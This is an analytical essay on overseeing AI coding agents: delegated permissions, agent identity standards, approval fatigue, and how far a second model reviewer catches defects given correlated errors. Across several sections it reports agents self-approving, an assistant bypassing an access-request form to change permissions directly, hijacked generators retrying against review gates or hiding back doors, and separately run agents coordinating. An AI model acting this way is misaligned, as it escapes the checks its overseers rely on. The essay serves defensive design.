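A classifier can miss some of these requests, so it is safer to have ordinary code start the reviewer with instructions and evidence that the generator cannot edit. Jing's tests excluded collusion between agents, so they don't show how well such a design would work.

An agent can also approve its own actions if it controls the screen where a person is supposed to approve them. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, says that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can click the button itself. For riskier actions, he recommends requiring something the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login secret held on the person's device).

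### Why authority should shrink as it passes down

If a sub-agent can do more than the agent instructing it, the instructing agent gains the extra power simply by asking. A request should therefore carry only the permissions that everyone in the chain holds. Suppose the maintainer can read, write and merge in 50 repositories, and the generator can read and write in the calendar repository alone. The generator asks a search helper, which can read all 50, to find some code. The permissions for that request are

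A(request) = A(maintainer) ∩ A(generator) ∩ A(helper)

which leaves reading the calendar repository. Adding another agent to the chain can remove permissions but never add any.

This rule also prevents the self-approval described above. The generator may not approve, so a reviewer acting at its request may not either. An approval is valid only if the maintainer or the code that runs the pipeline requested it.

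Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can also branch and merge. If a payroll agent uses the same search helper, the helper must compute the intersection of permissions separately for each request. If it pooled its callers' permissions, the generator could get payroll files through the helper.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says that an agent working for one person should keep its own identity, and that each request should also carry the person's. The agent may do only what both it and the person are permitted to do. An agent that sorts support tickets for a whole business acts for no single employee, so he would give it only its own identity, with narrow permissions. For an agent that changes a company's infrastructure, he also separates permission to propose a change from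 permission to apply it.

### A token with two names

Vuppala's example shows how such a request could work. An employee called Emily asks an assistant to get her access to view a dashboard:

1. The system identifies Emily from her login and finds the dashboard in a catalogue of what she may discover. A policy check confirms that she may request access.
2. The assistant shows her the exact request. When she confirms it, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.
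3. The request system accepts one submission that matches the record. If the connection fails and the assistant tries again, it gets the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.
4. The designated approver agrees, and a separate service grants the access using a credential that the assistant never sees.

Two existing standards cover parts of this, though neither specifies what Emily may delegate. OAuth Token Exchange lets the assistant act for Emily under its own identity, with both identities recorded, so the application can tell the assistant's calls from hers. Rich Authorization Requests let a client request permission for one action on one resource, which an ordinary OAuth scope expresses poorly.

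One of Vuppala's tests shows why the last step matters. A tester told an assistant that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly. With a shared administrator's account, it could have succeeded, and the log would have shown an administrator granting access.

NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* notes that OAuth's delegation mechanisms suit one agent acting for one person. If that agent delegates to a second, which calls a third, the record of who asked for what can become fragmented.

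### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is still working out how organisations should identify agents. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. In August, NIST argued that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. Under this approach, two agents with one operator would have separate credentials, but both would be bound to the same party's identity.

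NIST published ten principles on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. They call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, human involvement when the stakes are higher, and a log that the agent cannot alter. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. More than 600 responses to the concept paper helped shape the principles.

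NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and a practical guide, but according to its cybersecurity centre's project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project is still soliciting comments, and a draft project description is future work. Guidance on cloud identity tokens is further along. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA completed it in September, and that it includes only high-level considerations for AI.

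### What the 93 per cent figure shows

In many designs, a person gives final approval to the agent's action. Users approved 93 per cent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, a widely quoted figure that suggests people do this badly. The figure comes from Anthropic's engineering post about auto mode, a feature launched in March 2026. The post mentions it in passing, without the number of users, the period or a breakdown by risk.

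The figure means that users approved about 13 commands for each one they refused. It doesn't show that they approved dangerous commands or failed to read the prompts. If 93 of every 100 commands were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 93 per cent of all commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate is 97 per cent and that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. People may pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, but they may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different solution.

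Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it missed.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot fully explain the misses, because even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer who could lose a real database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default.

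Frequent prompts can also lead people to remove the check. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite a branch's history. The user has an advantage over the classifier here because they know what they meant, but only if they read the approval prompt.

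### How much review people could absorb

The same problem affects whole code changes, where reviewers have more to read. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, or 2.09 times as many. (This average covers the 564 developers with at least three active months.)

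Total volume grew more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

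If the shares and the volumes refer to roughly the same months, the total number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds (0.21 × 3.1 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 1.7), even though their share fell. The number of reviewers grew by a similar proportion, which suggests that careful review grew with staff numbers rather than with the amount of code. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment.

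By the end, the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI, so AI tools were writing most of the code and reviewing most of it. Even if the tools had different credentials, they worked for one owner. He and colleagues found that developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and that quick bug fixes were no more common after AI-written changes. These results suggest that quality did not fall suddenly, but the measures don't cover security flaws, outages or code that becomes harder to maintain. The company encouraged AI use and set no spending limit, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

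Evidence from public projects is mixed on how often a second person reviews AI-assisted code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the typical rate for those with traceable use was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people together with AI closed without an explicit review. Changes from developers with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members.

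### Which actions need a person

US officials at a conference in October 2026 disagreed about human approval. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said the "human has always to be in the loop", according to MeriTalk. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited contract support. He preferred to restrict agents' privileges, monitor the agents continuously and have them report back.

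The main argument for having a person approve every consequential action is accountability. A person can explain a decision and face consequences for a bad one, and nobody has to predict which actions will be dangerous. But accountability weakens if the person approves by reflex, because the log then records an approval with little judgement behind it. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of NIST's August post, reports that NIST compares this to the fatigue people feel when a login system keeps asking them to confirm. NIST points to an alternative in which somebody approves a "flight plan" beforehand and the system stops the agent if it departs from the plan.

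Others would involve a person only in rare, irreversible actions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Thakker's policy for coding agents lets approved build and test commands run freely but requires a person's approval for anything that changes shared infrastructure or data.

But irreversible actions are not always rare. A support agent may send hundreds of emails a day and cannot recall any of them. Thakker would also require approval before an agent that has read untrusted content sends data out or takes a consequential action. For a support agent that reads customers' mail, this could cover every reply. Reviewing only unusual actions would miss an attack he suggests companies rehearse, in which a hijacked agent leaks other customers' records a few at a time in ordinary replies.

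The evidence favours having coding agents ask for approval less often. Most of their mistakes stay in a branch or a sandbox where somebody can undo them, and frequent prompts make people pay less attention to the few that matter. The support agent needs limits on which records it can read and where it can send them, because a person who approves hundreds of replies a day is unlikely to notice one extra record.

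Fewer approval prompts would not be enough, since even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands. For a payment or a software release, the approver should be someone other than the person who launched the agent. The approver also needs time to examine the exact action and evidence not written by the agent.

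## How much a second model adds

People can read only some of the code that agents write, so many projects have a second model review it. Separate sessions and credentials keep a hijacked agent from approving its own change. How many more defects the review catches depends instead on how good the reviewer is and whether it tends to miss the same defects as the other checks.

### Why miss rates do not multiply

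Suppose a reviewer misses 10 per cent of the defects in the calendar project, and the maintainer adds a second reviewer with the same miss rate. A change merges only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, so that a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely, both miss the same defect with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. A third such reviewer would reduce this to 0.001.

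Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why such figures are usually too good. They studied systems that run several separately written programs for the same job, so that one program's mistake need not do any harm. Their argument rests on the fact that some cases are harder than others for everybody, and it applies equally to reviewers. Let θ(x) be the probability that a reviewer misses defect x. The miss rate of one reviewer is the average of θ over all defects, written E[θ]. Two reviewers who judge x separately both miss it with probability θ(x)², so their joint miss rate is

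E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate at which both reviewers would miss a defect if their errors were independent. The variance is zero only if every defect is equally hard to find. Otherwise, both reviewers miss the same defect more often than the product of their miss rates.

For example, suppose 90 per cent of defects are easy to catch and 10 per cent are hard, and each reviewer misses 5 per cent of the easy ones and 55 per cent of the hard ones. One reviewer misses 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 10 per cent of all defects. Two reviewers both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25 per cent.

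| Reviewers | Missed if errors are independent | Missed with easy and hard defects |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 3.25% |
| Three | 0.1% | About 1.7% |

Each reviewer leaves a harder set of defects for the next. Hard defects are a tenth of the total, but they make up 55 per cent of those that get past one reviewer and 93 per cent of those that get past two. The second reviewer therefore misses about a third of the defects the first one missed, although it would miss only a tenth of all defects.

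Tests have the same effect. If they catch the easy defects before the review, the reviewer will miss a larger share of the remaining ones than its overall miss rate suggests. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which testing makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

A different kind of reviewer can do better. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, describe how Littlewood and Miller extended the argument to programs that come from different development processes. If reviewers A and B find different defects hard, the variance gives way to a covariance:

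E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance between two reviewers' misses can be negative. Suppose B, like A, misses 55 per cent of one tenth of defects and 5 per cent of the rest, but the tenth that is hard for B does not overlap with the tenth that is hard for A. Together they miss only 0.75 per cent of defects, compared with 1 per cent if their misses were independent. If half of each reviewer's hard defects are also hard for the other, they miss 2 per cent. The benefit of a different model depends on how much the hard cases overlap, which only measurement can establish.

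### Separately written programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson reported the classic test of whether programs that people develop independently also fail independently. They first presented the results in 1985. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

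Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The number of shared failures does seem to vary. Almeida and colleagues cite later work in which better training and a stable specification greatly reduced it.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents. They combined five agent systems and 23 models with three programming languages, which gave 69 attempts, and 48 of them produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. In the million-input run, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

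Most of the faulty programs shared one mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains the points. Many instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger, so these programs wrongly reported that the points did not fit. Programs by different agents in different languages failed on the same inputs.

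Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three programs and had each group decide by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Voting mainly removed the extremes. The worst program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting did not correct the shared mistake when at least two members of a group had made it.

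This result slightly overstates the benefit of voting. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, so any group with at least two of them had no failures either. Such groups account for 10,296 of the 11,844 groups without a failure, or about 87 per cent.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent errors would have given. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30 per cent. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the style of the prompt, so a maintainer probably gets little diversity by giving one model two different prompts.

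### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many more models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choice. On a leaderboard of 349 models with more options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent for random choice.

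Using models from different companies only partly solves the problem of shared errors. On the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs. On the smaller one, the difference was only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. More accurate models agreed more in their errors even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the models came from the same company.

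These percentages count only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often a second reviewer fails, but they help explain how it fails. Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers, and the judges marked a wrong answer as right when they would have given it themselves. Similarly, a reviewer that misunderstands time zones in the same way as the generator will find nothing wrong with the calendar fix.

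A fairer measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy, since two very accurate models agree on most cases anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement means both reviewers are right or both are wrong. The two reviewers in the table each catch 90 per cent of defects, so they would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance. They actually agree 86.5 per cent of the time, which gives k = 0.25. A k of 0 would mean independence, and 1 would mean they always succeed and fail together. Goel and colleagues refine the measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

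Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after they controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that trend continues, the benefit of adding a second model will fall further short of what it would be if the models' mistakes were independent, although each model will make fewer mistakes. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

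### Models reviewing model-written work

Agreement on exam questions is only indirect evidence about code review, where the reviewer reads someone else's work instead of producing its own answer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were then planted in each, 150 in all. Models searched for the errors in 900 review sessions, some with a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 and others with GPT-5.4 or one of two Gemini models.

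One review by the same model, Claude, and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7 per cent). Two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7 per cent). Claude and GPT-5.4 still missed more of the same errors than independent checkers would. Under Nogueira and colleagues' formula, two independent checkers that miss F₁ and F₂ out of T cases would be expected to both miss F₁F₂/T of them. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so the expected overlap was about 54, but they both missed 65.

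The difference between the models may not have caused the gain. GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer in these runs, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. The scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair, because it relied partly on Korean keywords and 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the main comparison were in English. Song, who worked alone, left out one run because its records might not have been genuine model output, and could not check the other same-model records against the original output.

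Same-model reviews in a new session were only slightly more accurate than reviews in the session that had produced the work, and the difference was not significant. A second review in the original session did significantly worse than a review in a new one. A new session also protects against injected instructions, but Song did not test this benefit.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether review improved the final program. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a complete program, either the unchanged draft or a corrected version. The researchers then ran that program on hidden tests.

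| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |

GPT-5.5 failed on 33 problems when it worked alone. It fixed 21 of these by reviewing its own drafts, and Claude's review fixed 26. Most of the benefit therefore came from reviewing the drafts at all, and using Claude, a different and stronger model, added only a little more. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it broke more programs than it fixed, often by replacing a working draft with a new design.

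A reviewer that can only record a verdict cannot break code in this way, which is another reason to deny it write access. At worst it rejects a sound change. This is a concern because *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models tend to criticise correct code too much and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. If two reviewers each reject 10 per cent of sound changes independently and a merge needs both approvals, the pipeline blocks 19 per cent of sound changes. The figure is lower if their errors overlap. Two reviewers that always agreed would block only 10 per cent, but the second would catch nothing new.

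Some models are much worse than others at judging their own work. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had models modernise old code and then judge whether the program still behaved as before. In 262 cases the new code behaved differently, and the model that wrote it approved it in 83 (31.7 per cent). Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while five others missed between 20 and 100 per cent. One model changed the program's behaviour in 65 per cent of its attempts but caught every case. An owner therefore cannot infer how well a model reviews from how well it writes, and has to test its reviewing on planted defects.

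### Retries

A generator whose change fails review normally tries again. Suppose a gate passes a bad change 2 per cent of the time, like the pair of reviewers above whose hard defects half overlap. If it passes each attempt with probability q, and attempts are independent, at least one of n attempts gets through with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.02, this probability is 5.9 per cent after three attempts, 18 per cent after ten and 64 per cent after fifty. Fifty attempts may take an agent less than a day, and the 49 refusals may go unnoticed.

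The formula again assumes independence, but this time the assumption overstates the risk of sending the same code back to the reviewer. Suppose one bad change in ten has a 20 per cent chance of passing the gate on each attempt and the rest have none, so that the average is still 2 per cent. If the generator keeps resubmitting the same bad change, the probability that it ever gets through cannot exceed 10 per cent. However, the variation between runs in Jing's study shows that a model may well change its verdict on the same code.

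A generator that writes a new version each time comes closer to the formula, because each version may be one that the gate wrongly accepts. If a hijacked generator can read the reasons for each refusal, it can also do better than chance by using them to find wording that the reviewer accepts. But hiding the reasons would make it harder for honest generators to correct their mistakes.

The simplest defence is a limit on attempts. Macedo recommends a budget ceiling and a check for lack of progress, and insists that a loop that runs out of budget must never count as a success. In the calendar project, the issue could go to the maintainer after three refusals. The merger would have to count attempts per issue, because a count per branch would restart whenever the generator opened a new branch. The arithmetic for such limits is simple, but Macedo did not test them experimentally, and none of the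 review studies above measured repeated attempts to get a bad change approved.

### Different information, tests and random assignment

Giving the reviewer different information could also make its errors less like the generator's. In the purchasing example, the second check was worth having because the warehouse clerk could see the loading bay. Song tried a simple version by withholding the original request from the reviewers. The two Gemini models' scores rose by 2 to 3 points, and GPT-5.4's stayed about the same. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the smaller Gemini model's gain shrank when failed sessions counted as zero.

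Withholding information from a reviewer also doesn't give it independent evidence. A reviewer that never sees the issue is safe from instructions hidden in it, but it cannot tell whether the change fixes the reported fault. It would be better to have ordinary code export a calendar with the old and new versions and show the reviewer the dates, because the generator has no part in producing that evidence. Song's experiment doesn't show how much this would help.

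Executable tests are the most promising addition, because a test checks what the program does instead of how convincing the code looks. Resubmitting an unchanged program does not help the generator either, since the same program and inputs give the same result. But a test catches only the faults it covers. All 48 programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment had passed 200 random tests, and 21 later turned out to be faulty. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about an 8 per cent chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests. A single test with a long, flat triangle would have exposed the circle mistake every time.

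Someone has to think of that triangle, and a model that misunderstands the problem when writing the code may repeat the mistake when writing the test. The specification in that experiment was ambiguous about how to compare angles, and some programs failed because they compared them differently from the reference program. The maintainer's check of the test against the issue, described earlier, addresses the risk of such misunderstandings. *Reason Less, Verify More* found that small executable checks could help agents complete tasks, but the two reviewer studies did not compare tests with an additional model. Xiang and colleagues did not allow the reviewer in their study to run anything.

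Random assignment, which Clark and Wilson suggested for clerks, achieves nothing when the reviewers are copies of one model, because an attacker who can mislead one copy can probably mislead the next. It can help when the models differ. If an injected comment fools one of five models, a random draw has a 20 per cent chance of picking that model, whereas a fixed reviewer might be that model every time. But if the pipeline draws a new reviewer for every attempt, the chance rises to 49 per cent after three attempts. The pipeline should therefore draw once per issue and keep the result hidden from the generator. Neither Song nor Xiang and colleagues tested random assignment, so the case for it rests on this reasoning.

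### Collusion without recruiting

Separation of duties among people relies partly on the fear of being caught. Agents don't have this fear, which is why Parkinson and colleagues wanted their privilege budget enforced. A log with the reviewer's name on every approval helps the owner investigate a bad merge, but it gives a reviewing agent no reason to be more careful. It deters the people who run the agents, so it matters who is accountable for them.

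Agents also lack the usual motive for fraud, since a reviewing agent has no use for a share of the money. The greater danger is text that misleads several agents at once, or a goal their owner gave all of them, such as closing as many issues as possible.

Two copies of the same model can fail together without colluding. In the earlier example, one colleague in five would agree to help the buyer, so two would both agree only one time in 25 if they decided independently. If a comment in the code persuades a model one time in five because of how it is worded, a copy that reads the same comment will usually respond the same way, so the chance of misleading both stays close to one in five. A colleague who refuses can also report the request, but a model that rejects a manipulative comment leaves no warning unless the software records the refusal. The pipeline should therefore send such refusals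 to the maintainer instead of just asking for another attempt.

Models can also coordinate deliberately. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that separately run agents had coordinated with one another. Measures of correlated errors do not cover this risk, because they come from models that answered or reviewed separately. Coordination is harder if only the change itself and fixed kinds of evidence can pass between the generator and reviewer, although the code can still carry a message.

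### One stronger model with good tests

A maintainer could instead spend the reviewer's budget on a better generator and better tests. Xiang and colleagues' results support this for ordinary mistakes. Claude alone solved 106 of the 116 problems for 23 cents each, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer solved 104 for 44 cents each. No reviewed pair did better than Claude alone. Song's comparison also supports this, since two reviews by the stronger reviewer did about as well as one review from each model.

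Adding more models does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but some correct answers were outvoted because the other models tended to make the same mistake. The comparison somewhat favours the single model, because the researchers needed the correct answers to identify the best one. A project without an answer key may choose a worse model.

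*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can take over from human reviewers. To guard against missed defects, it proposes requiring unanimous approval from several independent agents, possibly based on different models. It acknowledges that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. The evidence on shared errors suggests that unanimous approval would catch fewer defects than its supporters might hope, and the figures on false denials suggest that it would block more changes that are sound.

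To reduce honest mistakes, then, a maintainer should usually pay for a stronger generator and tests aimed at likely faults before paying for another reviewer. But Xiang and colleagues tested only self-contained problems, and both companies have since released newer models. The reviewer also could not run the code, so the study probably understates what a reviewer with a sandbox could do.

The argument is weaker when an attacker is involved. A stronger generator still reads the outsider's issue, and if the attacker takes control of the generator, any back door it writes may be harder to spot. Tests will not find a back door that stays inactive while they run. A reviewer with its own credential gives the attacker another check to get past, although a comment that misled one agent has a good chance of misleading the other if both use the same model. In Xiang and colleagues' study, a review added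 12 to 25 cents per problem, which is little to pay for a change that will run on users' computers. But the maintainer should not expect two approvals to reduce the risk by as much as multiplying their miss rates would suggest.
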